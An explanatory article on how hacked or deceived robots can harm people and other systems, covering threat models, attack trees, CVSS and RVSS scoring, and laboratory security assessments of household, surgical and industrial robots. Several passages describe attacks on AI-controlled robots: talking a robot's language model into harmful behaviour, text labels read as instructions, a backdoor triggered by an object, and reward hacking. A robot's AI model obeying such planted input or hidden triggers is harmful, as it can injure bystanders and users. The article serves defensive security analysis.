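# Compromised Robots as a Means of Attack on People and Other Systems

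## How a robot can become a means of attack

Robots work in factories, hospitals, shopping centres and private gardens, and many now connect to the internet. An attacker who takes control of one from outside, or feeds it false information, can exploit its ability to move, see and reach other computers. This problem concerns both machine safety, which studies how equipment hurts people by accident, and computer security, which studies intruders, but for a long time neither field covered it properly. *Robot hazards* (2018), a review of robot accidents, criticised manufacturers for ignoring security. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a form of review), Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) classified 39 known attacks on humanoid robots alone.

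### Robot, compromise and attack vector

The international standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. This covers welding arms, robotic vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, and two-legged machines. A note to the definition adds that the robot includes its control system, so an intruder who takes over that system has taken over the robot without touching it.

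A robot is compromised when someone who has no right to direct it controls or deceives any part of it. An attacker might take control with a stolen password or, more subtly, deceive the robot by putting a false image in front of its camera. A robot vacuum cleaner that still cleans the floor as its owner wishes is compromised if a stranger is watching through its camera.

An attack vector is the route or instrument by which an attack reaches its target. Here the vector is the robot, and the target is a person, a building or another machine. Security engineers also use the term more narrowly, for the route into a flawed product. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, includes an "Attack Vector" entry that records how close the attacker must get. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) entered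 "Adjacent" for a flaw in the conversation app of Reachy Mini, a social robot, because anyone on the same local network could change the robot's personality settings. An attacker could then use the robot to reach whoever was talking with it.

### Accident, misuse, disabling, and attack through the robot

In a 1979 accident at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, a parts-retrieval arm struck Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker, in the head and killed him. *Robot hazards* recounts that there was no fence or alarm and that the arm had no way to sense a person.

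Misuse starts with someone who is entitled to give the robot orders. Robots that take instructions in ordinary language make misuse easier because the user needs no technical skill. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that run on large AI models, cites experiments in which Robey and colleagues talked the four-legged Unitree Go2 into harmful behaviour that its language model should have refused. An owner could do the same. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) places misuse on a scale from idly testing what the robot will agree to, up to deliberate weaponisation. By the definition above, a robot misused by its owner is not compromised, but it would be if a stranger gained access to the conversation and typed the same words.

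An attack can also aim only to take the robot away from its operator. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes such a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. An attacker on the local network could cut off the operator and stop them from regaining control, perhaps ending a patrol. Disabling a robot can also cause harm. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a window-cleaning robot and concluded that an attacker within radio range could switch off its suction motors while it clung to the glass.

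An attack through a robot harms people or things other than the robot itself. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention a demonstration in which Giese and Luedtke hijacked Ecovacs household robots over Bluetooth and turned on their cameras and microphones. The robots still worked, and in a real attack the victims would have been the people in the room.

### The parts of a robot and what each is worth to an attacker

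Gong and colleagues divide a robot into seven components, while *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four layers, from physical hardware up to the cloud. Both reviews stress that a problem in one part usually spreads to others. The order below follows information from the sensors to the motors, then to the systems around the robot.

A robot perceives its surroundings through cameras, laser scanners and microphones. An attacker who can read this data can use the robot to spy, and one who can falsify it can influence every later decision without sending a command. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an attacker who edits warning signs out of the camera image, so that the robot enters a hazardous area. An attacker may not need access to the software to falsify the input. *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, assumes one adversary who only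 places text labels on objects, which the model then reads as input.

The planner chooses the robot's steps based on the instruction and the sensor data. In recent robots, the planner is often a language model or a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. An attacker who controls the planner can choose the task, and each movement in a harmful task may look ordinary. For example, a robot can mix bleach with ammonia, a hazard Sinha and colleagues mention, while staying far below any limit on speed or force. An attacker may also compromise the model before the robot is delivered by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen signal.

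The controller is the computer that turns tasks into motor commands, so an attacker who controls it can set the path and speed of every movement. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports a 2026 flaw in the software of Universal Robots' collaborative robots, which are industrial arms designed to work near people without a cage. If the user had enabled a certain network service on the arm, anyone who could reach that service could take complete control of the controller. A robot's parts also exchange messages over an internal network, which is often its weakest point. *RIPA* notes that ROS 2, a widely used message system for robots, commonly runs without authentication or encryption, so one hostile program on the robot can pose as the others.

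Safety functions stop or limit the robot to protect people. They include emergency stops, speed limits, and power and force limiting, which keeps the force of contact with a person below set limits. Disabling a safety function doesn't move the robot, but it increases the harm a later movement can do. An attacker who can trigger a stop at will can leave the operator with a stationary robot. Some safety functions are software filters that check each planned motion. *Not an Accident* (2026) deals with attacks that exploit gaps in such a filter on humanoids, where the shape that must avoid collisions changes with every pose.

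Commands that reach the motors directly skip any checks in the planner and the controller. The Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that drives its wearer's legs, accepted commands, including motor commands, from any nearby device over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link that many robots use for first set-up. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this a potential risk to the wearer's safety, but they did not try to cause an injury.

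Anyone who copies the phone app's credentials can do whatever the owner can do with the robot, possibly while the owner is using it. For example, another of the Vision 60 flaws let a modified app join a live session without the operator noticing.

The maker's cloud serves a whole fleet, meaning all the robots of one maker or operator that share a service or credentials, so an attack through it can affect many robots at once. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found the same login built into every Hookii lawn mower. With that login and an administrator account still on its default password, they could list 267 connected mowers and send commands to any of them. The cloud usually also distributes software updates, so an attacker with access to it may be able to replace the robots' programs.

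An attack can spread from one robot to another through the links between them. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme found a way to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid from within Bluetooth range and, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., described it as suitable for a worm, malicious software that spreads from machine to machine on its own. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room. A hacked robot can also be used against other kinds of machines. *Robot hazards* quotes the researchers Cerrudo and Apa describing a hacked industrial arm as a platform for attacking other devices on the factory's network.

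### Safety and security

Feng and colleagues describe the traditional division, in which safety deals with random faults and unintended interactions, and security deals with deliberate adversaries. They note that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. A safety engineer asks how often a part will fail and adds protection until harm becomes rare enough. If two independent protections each fail once in a thousand demands, both fail together about once in a million. That figure does not apply when an intruder can switch off both and wait until somebody is within reach of the robot.

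CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the European standard for robotic lawn mowers, requires testers to check an electronic manual stop by introducing listed circuit faults one at a time and separately exposing the mower to electromagnetic disturbance. The software must also handle a table of specified errors. The clause includes no test in which a person sends the mower a valid command to restart. Safety fences can also fail in situations their design doesn't cover. A mesh fence around a robot at a Kawasaki plant in 1981 would have cut the power if unhooked, but Kenji Urada apparently jumped over it, and the robot's arm killed him.

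Safety and security overlap in robotics because a robot turns bad data into movement. If someone dazzles a laser scanner and the robot hits an obstacle it failed to detect, the collision is a safety incident caused by a security incident. An unlucky reflection could cause the same collision. A good safety function limits the damage in either case, provided an intruder cannot tamper with it. Safety and security requirements can also conflict. An emergency stop should work for any bystander who presses it, but if anyone on the network can send a stop command, an attacker can use it to disable the robot.

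### The kinds of harm

Sinha and colleagues write that abuse of chatbots yields harmful content, whereas abuse of robots yields property damage, bodily injury and loss of physical privacy. Injury can come from a blow or from support withdrawn at the wrong moment, as with the window cleaner's suction. Property damage includes damage to the goods a robot makes. *Robot hazards* warns that hacking one industrial robot could spoil the quality of an entire product line or halt a manufacturing run, costing millions of dollars. A robot can also spy where a fixed camera can't, since it can carry its sensors from room to room.

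An attacker can also use a compromised robot to break into a household's or factory's network, because the robot is already behind the firewall. Another use is deception. Surve and colleagues describe attacks that exploit people's trust in robots to mislead them during an interaction. A stranger who rewrites a companion robot's personality changes what its user hears from a familiar voice.

### One stolen credential, followed through

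Suppose a lawn mower has spinning blades, a camera, satellite positioning and a phone app, all connected through the maker's cloud. An attacker who steals a credential the cloud accepts gains control of one mower if each has its own credential, but may gain control of the whole fleet if the mowers share one, as at Hookii.

Causing bodily injury takes the most steps, and the CENELEC standard requires a safety function at nearly every one. The mower must first reach a person. In automatic mode, it may not cross the edge of its working area by more than its own length, and if it loses the signal that marks the area, the blades must stop within five seconds. These requirements can prevent injury to anyone beyond the lawn. However, the standard allows the boundary to be pre-programmed, and an attacker might redraw it. The limit also applies only in automatic mode, so it doesn't cover a mower that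 accepts remote steering as manual control.

Next, the mower must hit the person. Obstruction sensors should prevent a hard collision, and the standard caps the energy of an impact in automatic mode at 5 joules. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so the cap limits a 15-kilogram mower to about 0.8 metres per second on impact and a 90-kilogram one to about 0.33. Sensors vary in quality even without an attacker. Davis (2026), in *Mova LiDAX Pro 800 Review*, judged one new mower's object avoidance poor enough to be a possible hazard. If the mower then climbs onto somebody, it tilts, and the blades must stop within two seconds, but they could still injure a hand in that time.

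The last barrier is the manual stop, which must override all other controls. Restarting takes two separate actions, a code or several keystrokes, but the clause does not say that these must happen at the machine. Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* quotes a researcher who drove a hijacked mower onto a consenting reporter, who was unhurt. The researcher said that a remote command could undo the mower's emergency stop. The protection a stop gives therefore depends largely on where the maker put the safety function. A switch that physically cuts power to the blades still works when an attacker controls the main computer, but a button that only sends that computer a request may not.

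Damaging property takes fewer steps. The mower can flatten a flower bed inside its permitted area without triggering any safeguard, though the working-area limit should keep it out of the neighbour's garden.

Safety functions don't stop a robot from spying, because it doesn't have to move to do so. The Hookii mower sent its coordinates every 30 seconds and stored a three-dimensional map of the property, and a mower parked in its dock still has a camera. The safety sensors don't detect network intrusion either, although the cloud credential alone may not be enough for that. The attacker would probably need root access, meaning full control of the mower's operating system. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* lists scanning nearby networks and joining a botnet (a group of hijacked devices that attack together) among the possible uses of such machines. To deceive the owner, the attacker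 could show a false "blades stopped" notice in the app, or write to them in the maker's name with their address and the mower's serial number as proof. Only the false notice involves a physical hazard, and a blade brake that works without the app would still help against it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A threat model describes who might attack, with what access and to what end. It can show that a chain of events like the mower's is logically consistent, but not that anyone has the access it assumes. A laboratory assessment proves that a particular product accepted particular commands, and usually stops before any harm is done. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues confirmed that they could send commands to the mower fleet, but some of their exoskeleton findings came from reading code, without a working attack. Experiments on AI-driven robots report an attack success rate, the share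 of attempts that succeeded, which depends on the test scene and on how the study defined success. Injury measurements establish what a given force does to a body, whoever caused it. Accident records count real casualties, but *Robot hazards* notes that official records class most industrial-robot incidents as accidents, and an attack could easily go unnoticed among them. A published flaw proves that a way in existed, but not that anyone used it. When the Universal Robots flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no report of its exploitation. Confirmed incidents are the strongest evidence that attacks happen, but a lack of them is, on its own, only weak evidence that attacks don't. Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid in August 2025, when few humanoids were at work and hardly anyone was in a position to notice an attack.

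## Threat models and severity scores

Before anyone has attacked or tested a robot, an analyst can work out what harm it could do if compromised. The analyst starts with a threat model, then traces the routes from each attacker's access to a harm and ranks them so that the maker or owner knows which to close first. Ranking is the hardest step, because the usual methods come from office computing, where they largely ignore bodily harm, or from machine safety, where they assume that failures happen by chance.

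### Attackers by access

A hospital delivery robot might be a wheeled cabinet that carries medicines between wards, opens doors over the building's network and takes its jobs from a central server.

A remote attacker can work from anywhere with an internet connection, but needs something that the robot or its maker has exposed, usually a cloud service or an app account. One successful attack may give them access to a whole fleet, as the shared Hookii login would have done. An attacker within radio range has to come to the building, though a seat in the waiting room may be close enough for Bluetooth. They don't need a password for the hospital's network. An attacker on the local network has already got into something the robot trusts, perhaps through an infected office computer. Exploiting the flaws in the Universal Robots arms and the Vision 60 required this kind of access.

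Some attackers can physically reach the robot. A hospital delivery robot, unlike a server in a locked room, travels down public corridors. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less" for the same reason. Physical access can be enough to compromise a robot because, according to *Robot hazards*, it often gives access to the robot's unprotected internal network.

A login check doesn't stop an authorised user, such as a nurse or a service technician, because they already have a valid account. A nurse who makes the robot hit a colleague is misusing it, while a technician who uses a service account for something the hospital never permitted has compromised it.

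The last type of attacker is the supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, who can alter the firmware, an update or the AI model before the robot arrives. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues hid a backdoor in the model controlling a robot arm. The arm worked normally until a certain object came into view. The hospital's firewall and passwords do not protect against this kind of tampering.

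One kind of access often leads to another. Someone who spends five minutes alone with the robot's control cabinet may copy a credential that works from anywhere, so the analyst has to trace entire attack paths.

### An attack tree for a delivery robot

An attack tree puts the harm at the top and breaks it down into the conditions that would bring it about. A small tree for "the delivery robot harms a patient" could have three branches, any one of which is enough:

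- The robot hits someone. This needs all of the following:
  - the attacker influences its movement, through a cloud account, a flaw on the hospital network or false sensor data;
  - a person is in its path;
  - the protective stop fails, or the attacker disables it.
- A patient gets the wrong medicine. This needs both of the following:
  - the attacker changes the destination or opens a locked drawer;
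  - no nurse notices in time.
- Help reaches a patient late. This needs both of the following:
  - the attacker halts the robot in a lift or a narrow corridor;
  - nobody can push it aside quickly.

Analysts often estimate how much work each condition would take an attacker. If any one of several conditions is enough, they count the one that takes the least work, and if all are needed, they add the amounts together. Suppose, using invented figures, that getting in takes 20 days through the cloud or 5 through the hospital network, and that defeating the protective stop takes another 30. Causing a collision then takes 35 days, while blocking a corridor, which only requires getting in, takes 5. If the hospital fixes its network, the totals rise to 50 and 20 days. If it instead buys a protective stop that takes 100 days to defeat, causing a collision takes 105 days, but blocking a corridor still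 takes 5.

The tree holds only the routes that the analyst thought of. Reviews of known attacks help to fill it in.

### Known attacks, layer by layer

Surve and colleagues searched four academic databases for work published from 2015 to 2025, found 530 papers and kept 89. From these they took 39 attacks and 35 defences and assigned each to one of seven layers of a humanoid.

| Layer | Attacks | One example |
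|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | Manipulating a wireless charger's power supply so that the device overheats |
| Sensing and perception | 5 | Laser pulses that erase obstacles from a laser scanner's view |
| Data processing | 4 | Processor delays that made a small humanoid miss its balance deadlines and fall |
| Middleware (internal messages) | 4 | Replaying old sensor messages as if they were new |
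| Decision-making | 11 | Small, timed disturbances to balance readings, which made a four-legged robot fall in 87% of trials |
| Application | 5 | Taking command of robots left open on the internet |
| Social interface | 5 | Voice commands in ultrasound, which people nearby cannot hear |

The 39 entries are ideas that might work on humanoids, since researchers demonstrated many of them on other systems. The laser attack comes from research on self-driving cars, and another entry concerns a sabotaged drone propeller. Reward hacking, in which a robot learns to collect its training reward without doing the task, needs no attacker. The evidence from humanoids includes the fall in the table and the unencrypted camera and audio streams of Pepper, a social robot.

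The review is more useful for showing how one attack leads to the next. In one of its chains, an attacker overwrites the firmware through a hardware port. This biases the robot's estimate of its own position and motion, which then distorts its decisions with no further break-in. Detection also has to be fast, because control loops for walking and gripping often run in under 10 milliseconds. A detector that takes a second is too slow to prevent a fall, though it can explain one afterwards.

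Surve and colleagues also scored three humanoids on how well their defences cover the attacks that apply to them. Digit reached 79.5%, the G1 EDU 48.9% and Pepper 39.9%. The team worked from datasheets and other public documents and did not attack the robots. They warn against reading the scores as a ranking, because a simpler robot can score higher by lacking the parts an attacker would target.

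Feng and colleagues focus on failures that pass from one layer to the next, which they argue are missed by checks confined to one layer. An instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, and a corrupted sensor reading can enter the robot's plan undetected by any check on language.

On the delivery robot, such a chain could start with someone using laser pulses to hide a bed from the scanner. The scanner sends data in the correct format, and the internal network confirms that the data came from the scanner. The planner picks the shortest path through space that looks empty. The speed is within its limit and the instruction to take a box to ward 4 is harmless, so every check passes and the robot drives into the bed.

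Feng and colleagues want robots to check each planned action against physical constraints and to have hardware safeguards that act during the movement. The check would not help here if it relied on the same scanner's false readings. A contact bumper that cuts power to the motors could limit the damage because it works without the scanner.

### What a CVSS score measures

CVSS rates one flaw at a time. Its owner is FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams. Version 3.1, still in wide use, produces a base score from eight entries. Four describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to help. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means whether the attacker can read the data, change it or block access to it. The eighth, scope, records whether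 the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. If it doesn't, the formula is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth. For a flaw that gives full control to anyone on the internet without a password, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The three damage entries each take their highest value, 0.56, so impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8, in the "critical" band.

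The same flaw scores 9.8 whether it is in a toy robot, a vacuum cleaner or a 90-kilogram mower, because the scoring formula does not account for the machine's mass, speed or blades.

FIRST intended some of this. According to its *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score describes the fixed characteristics of a flaw and assumes a reasonable worst case across the places where people use the product. Owners can adjust the score for their own situation with "environmental" entries, but these don't help much with robots. The toy's owner can lower the score to 8.0 by marking all three kinds of damage as unimportant, but the mower's owner can't raise it above 9.8 by marking all three as vital, because the formula caps the adjusted impact at almost its original value. Changing the scope entry would raise the mower's score to 10, but it would do the same for the toy.

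Version 4.0 does include safety. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains in *Safety* that the Safety entry is "present" if the consequences could be at least "marginal" on the harm scale of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The maker can fill in this entry, but *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists it among the supplemental entries, which don't change the final score. Owners can change the score by setting a separate safety value, among the environmental entries, for cases where an attack could predictably injure someone. But few people see these adjusted scores. The US government's National Vulnerability Database, where many people look up flaws, publishes base scores and leaves environmental ones to its users.

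### A scoring system for robots

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to fill this gap. RVSS keeps the CVSS formula and adds a safety term to the impact. The term is zero if the flaw can't cause physical harm, 0.15 if it endangers the robot's surroundings and 0.35 if it endangers people. The formula multiplies the term by 1.2 and adds the result inside the square brackets.

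Applied to the three robots, for a flaw that became public within the last month, RVSS gives these scores:

| Robot | Safety entry | CVSS, from the internet | RVSS, from the internet | RVSS sum before the cap | RVSS, from the local network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | None | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.76 | 8.8 |
| Vacuum cleaner | Surroundings | 9.8 | 10 | 10.92 | 9.9 |
| 90 kg mower | People | 9.8 | 10 | 12.46 | 10 |

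The safety term separates the robots clearly, but the cap at 10 hides most of the difference. For a flaw that can be exploited from the internet, the vacuum cleaner and the mower both score 10 and the toy scores 9.8. RVSS also raises the scores of older flaws, to penalise makers who leave them unfixed, so the toy reaches 10 as well once the flaw has been public for more than a month. The scores differ more only for flaws that are harder to reach. The safety term is also coarse, since a robot that can bruise a foot and one that can kill both count as a danger to people.

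The change to physical access may matter more. CVSS gives attacks that require physical access a low weight of 0.2, on the assumption that a locked door protects the machine. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues kept that weight for isolated robots but used 0.4 for restricted areas and 0.62 for public places. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of the delivery robot but requires touching it scores 6.8 in CVSS, a "medium" rating. If the corridor counts as public, the same flaw scores 8.8 in RVSS without any safety term and 10 with the term for human safety.

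Access also explains the best-known contrast between CVSS and RVSS scores, which concerns a missing login check on Robotis robots. CVSS gives the flaw 9.1 and RVSS gives it 7.7. The RVSS score is lower because the analysts judged that an attacker would need to be near the robot and, in most cases, to touch it. The safety term raised the RVSS score from 6.6 to 7.7, even though the robots are mostly toys and teaching kits.

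The scoring of shared software is open to question. A bug that left ROS 2 hanging when it should have shut down scored 0 under CVSS and 5.9 under RVSS. The analysts reached the higher score by assuming that an attacker could use the bug to take control of a robot and endanger people, which nobody had shown. Scoring the worst plausible case keeps a flaw in a common component from being overlooked, but the score then depends as much on the analyst's assumptions as on the flaw.

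Few people outside the group that proposed RVSS appear to have used it, although its calculator is free and open. FIRST added safety to CVSS in its own way, and researchers used CVSS to score the Reachy Mini flaw in 2026.

### Failure rates and an attacker who chooses the moment

The CVSS base score does not include the likelihood of an attack. CVSS accounts for it only through an optional metric for how far exploit techniques have developed. Machine safety ratings, by contrast, depend on likelihood. Designers rate safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, corresponds to a rate between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours.

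A robot that runs nonstop works 8,760 hours a year. At the weaker end of level d, its protective stop would fail about once in 114 years, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots would have about nine failures a year. If someone is in the way in one of every hundred failures, the fleet would injure a person about once in eleven years.

Every step of that calculation depends on chance. The failure rate covers worn relays and broken wires, but not a stop that obeys a valid command from an intruder. The one-in-a-hundred figure applies only when the failure and the person coincide by accident, but an intruder watching through the camera can wait until somebody is there. The nine failures would be spread over the year, but one stolen fleet credential could affect all 1,000 robots on the same afternoon.

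Choosing a higher performance level doesn't solve this. ISO 13849-1, which defines the levels, bases the choice on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. An attacker who picks the moment can make the last two as bad as possible, which leads to level e if the injury could be serious. But level e only requires fewer random failures, so a part that meets it and accepts remote commands will still carry out hostile ones.

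The scores that Surve and colleagues gave the three humanoids have a similar weakness. Each score is based on an attack's impact multiplied by its estimated likelihood. The calculation treats defences as independent, so two defences that each stop half of all attempts are assumed to stop three quarters when combined. That assumption fails if an intruder can switch off both. Surve and colleagues tested their results by varying the inputs by up to 25% in 1,000 simulated runs. This covers small errors, but there have been hardly any attacks on humanoids to learn from, so a likelihood estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

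An analyst who can't estimate how likely an attack is can often still estimate how much harm it could do. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact*, for example, grades the possible consequences of a flaw regardless of how probable they are. Its lowest grade covers minor injuries at worst, and its upper grades include an operator's death and the loss of the whole machine.

A robot's mass and the top speed its motors can reach limit the energy it can deliver in a collision. Suppose the delivery robot weighs 80 kilograms and its software limits it to 0.5 metres per second. Its kinetic energy at that speed is 10 joules. If the motors can reach 1.5 metres per second, an intruder who removes the software limit can deliver 90 joules, so the analyst should plan for 90. The manufacturer can lower this maximum by fitting slower gearing, which no attacker can override through software, whatever their skill or resources.

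The bound is much weaker for harm that doesn't come from the robot's own motion. The gearing doesn't limit what a wrong drug does to a patient, or what someone might do after reading a false message on the robot's screen. Severity alone also doesn't show where to spend money first, since almost any robot with a blade or a heavy arm gets the top grade. The analyst also needs a proxy for likelihood, and the access an attack requires is probably the best available, because the analyst can test it without forecasting anyone's intentions.

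### Scenarios from the police

Police forces use scenarios to plan for machines that are not yet common. On 8 December 2025 the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a report on robots, drones and other unmanned systems, with scenarios set in 2035. According to *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* (Hart, 2025), the scenarios include criminals who hijack care robots in hospitals and homes to spy on families, steal sensitive information, manipulate victims or groom children. Europol's researchers also expect police to find it harder to tell whether a robot misbehaved by accident or because someone intended it to.

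These scenarios are expert judgement and carry no probabilities. A Europol spokesperson said that the agency "can't predict the future" and had tried to anticipate plausible futures. The report's account of the present has a firmer basis, though it mostly concerns drones. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises Europol's finding that organised crime began using unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and under water in 2022, and that police still have limited means to counter them at scale. But those criminals mostly used their own machines, so the finding is poor evidence of how often anyone will hijack somebody else's.

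Hart interviewed two roboticists about the scenarios. Martim Brandão of King's College London thought it plausible that hacked home or care robots would be used for surveillance and blackmail, because there are so many of these robots and they depend on the internet. He noted that similar incidents had already happened. He was less confident about the terrorism and riot scenarios. He also said Europol had left out one kind of attacker, the police and intelligence agencies themselves, which might exploit flaws in home robots or create new ones. Giovanni Luca Masala of the University of Kent pointed out that the number of robots in 2035 will depend on cost and mass production as well as on technology.

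## Security assessments of real robots in the laboratory

Researchers attack robots they own to test whether an attacker can get the access that a threat model assumes. Each assessment covers one product, often in one software version.

### The steps of an assessment

The team first chooses a robot, and cost limits the choice more than it does with phones or routers. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) put the price of their set-up, including the arm, its cage and the installation, at about $75,000 in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, Cerrudo and Apa (2017) avoided much of this expense by studying firmware, control software and phone apps, often without the robot, because they reasoned that these components provide most of a robot's functions. This method can find flaws, but it can't show how they affect a moving robot.

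Next the team maps every interface through which the robot accepts data. An industrial arm may have a network socket for the factory, another for technicians, a USB port, and a modem for remote maintenance by the manufacturer. Manufacturers' documents are very useful for this. Quarta and colleagues learned most of what they needed from free manuals, and ABB, which made their arm, offered downloads of the controller's software and a simulator that shares most of its code.

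The team then looks for flaws by trying each interface without a password, sending input that the software doesn't expect, and reverse engineering programs to see how they work.

The assessment then tests whether an attacker can use a flaw to control the motors. A flaw may expose only a log file or the camera, or it may give full control of movement, and reading the code doesn't always show which. Researchers often don't complete this step because the test could wreck the robot or hurt someone, so they infer the result instead.

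Last, the team tells the maker and usually allows some months for a fix before publishing.

### Three household robots in 2009

Denning, Matuszek and colleagues bought three robots in October 2008 for a study at the University of Washington, published as *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (2009). The Rovio was a webcam on wheels that let adults look around their homes remotely. The Spykee was a similar machine sold as a toy for children. The RoboSapien V2 was a toy humanoid with gripping hands and an infrared remote control.

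Anyone who could reach the Rovio over a network could watch and listen through it, even if the owner had set a password. The Spykee encrypted its link to a distant user but never checked who was at the other end, so an attacker between them could capture the login and the video. The Spykee chimed when somebody logged on, but an intruder could immediately turn down the volume. Driving either robot required a valid login, which Denning and colleagues could get by eavesdropping. They did not try more advanced attacks because the simple ones were enough.

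Denning's team also tested what an intruder could do with each robot. The Rovio and the Spykee could only push light objects along the floor. The RoboSapien could reach about 50 centimetres up and lift 250 grams, but it failed to open a door or light a match. It could pick up a set of keys, so the team combined it with the Rovio. They steered the RoboSapien remotely with its ordinary controller and an infrared repeater, and had it hold up the keys while the Rovio filmed them. Other researchers had already shown how to copy a key from a photograph. Denning's team did not make a copy, and a real burglar would first have had to get a repeater into the house or take over a device there that sends infrared. Still, a manufacturer that tests only its own product would miss this kind of attack.

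The paper's more serious warnings are conjecture that Denning and colleagues did not test. The Rovio's maker advertised it for visiting elderly relatives, and the researchers pointed out that an intruder could use it to trip an elderly person, or to confuse someone with dementia by playing sounds.

### A surgical robot in 2015

In *To Make a Robot Secure*, another University of Washington group, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), attacked a far more capable machine, the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. While an operator used it to move rubber blocks, the researchers interfered with the network link between the operator's console and the robot. When they dropped, delayed or reordered commands, the instruments moved jerkily and became hard to control. The researchers could also take over the robot completely.

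The Raven II surgical robot had a safety function that stopped it automatically if it received a command for an unsafe movement. The researchers could halt the robot by deliberately sending such commands, and keep it halted by repeating them. The experiment used a research platform and no patient, so it doesn't show how a commercial system on a hospital's own network would respond to the same attack. Other groups have since tried to detect injected commands before the instruments carry them out.

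### An industrial arm in Milan: the attacker and the robot

Quarta and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro produced the most complete assessment of an industrial robot from this period. *Rogue Robots*, by Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, described the same experiments for a wider audience.

The tested robot was an ABB IRB 140, an arm with six joints that lifts up to 6 kilograms and must work in a cage. Its controller is a cabinet containing several computers. The main computer interprets programs and plans paths, and the axis computer drives the motors. A separate safety board, built mostly from relays and fixed circuits, blocks the robot in dangerous conditions, and users can't reprogram it. The operator holds a teach pendant, a rugged tablet with a joystick, an emergency stop and a "dead-man" switch that the operator must keep pressed while moving the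 arm manually. Both the stop and the switch are wired directly to the safety board.

The study considers attackers who want to spoil products, damage machines, injure people, halt production, or steal data. The team assumed that a network attacker had already reached the factory network and left open how, though it noted that some controllers were reachable from the internet. A physical attacker may be the operator, or a contractor who plugs a device into the controller's open service socket. The team considered the contractor more powerful than the operator because the socket connects directly to several of the controller's subsystems. Neither kind of attacker needs inside knowledge, and either could practise on a used arm with the same type of controller, bought for roughly $25,000 to $35,000.

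The team then set out three requirements that any industrial robot should meet. Accuracy means that the robot reads its sensors precisely and moves within an acceptable margin of error. Safety means that it gives operators correct information, lets them start emergency procedures, and carries those out quickly and safely. Integrity, which in CVSS concerns data, here means that the controller keeps bad control logic from damaging the robot. The team defined an attack as any physical damage or breach of these requirements that starts with a digital intrusion.

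From this the team derived five classes of attack.

| Class of attack | What the attacker changes | Requirements at risk | How far the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the control loop | Settings for how each joint corrects its position | All three | Ran it on the arm |
| Tampering with calibration | Stored corrections for the position sensors | All three | Loaded false values but never started the arm |
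| Tampering with production logic | The program that the arm carries out | All three | Gained the ability to load programs, with no separate test described |
| Falsifying the displayed state | What the operator sees on the pendant | Safety | Ran it on the pendant |
| Changing the true state | For example, manual mode to automatic | All three | Mainly inferred from another robot's software |

### What the Milan team did to the arm

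The intrusion relied on ordinary flaws. The firmware contained a login that owners couldn't change, and memory errors let the team run its own code without logging in. Once inside, the researchers switched off the user accounts and installed their own software on the controller and the pendant, neither of which checked who had written the software it loaded.

They then tried to break each requirement, beginning with accuracy. An industrial arm constantly measures the angle of each joint and corrects any difference from the planned angle. One setting, the proportional gain, determines how hard the motor responds to a given difference. The team halved it for the first joint and programmed the arm to move in a straight line. The tool strayed from its normal path by less than 2 millimetres. According to Maggi and colleagues, an operator standing beside the arm wouldn't have noticed, yet an error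 of that size can ruin a machined part. Checking the arm's program wouldn't have revealed the fault, which lay in a settings file.

This result has the best support, because the researchers recorded the path with and without the attack. Its consequences for customers are less certain. A weak weld in a car body could kill someone, but it would first have to get past quality control, and Maggi and colleagues accept that this would take a breakdown at every step of production. They also describe a scenario, which they call hypothetical, in which an attacker keeps a list of the spoiled batches and sells it to the manufacturer.

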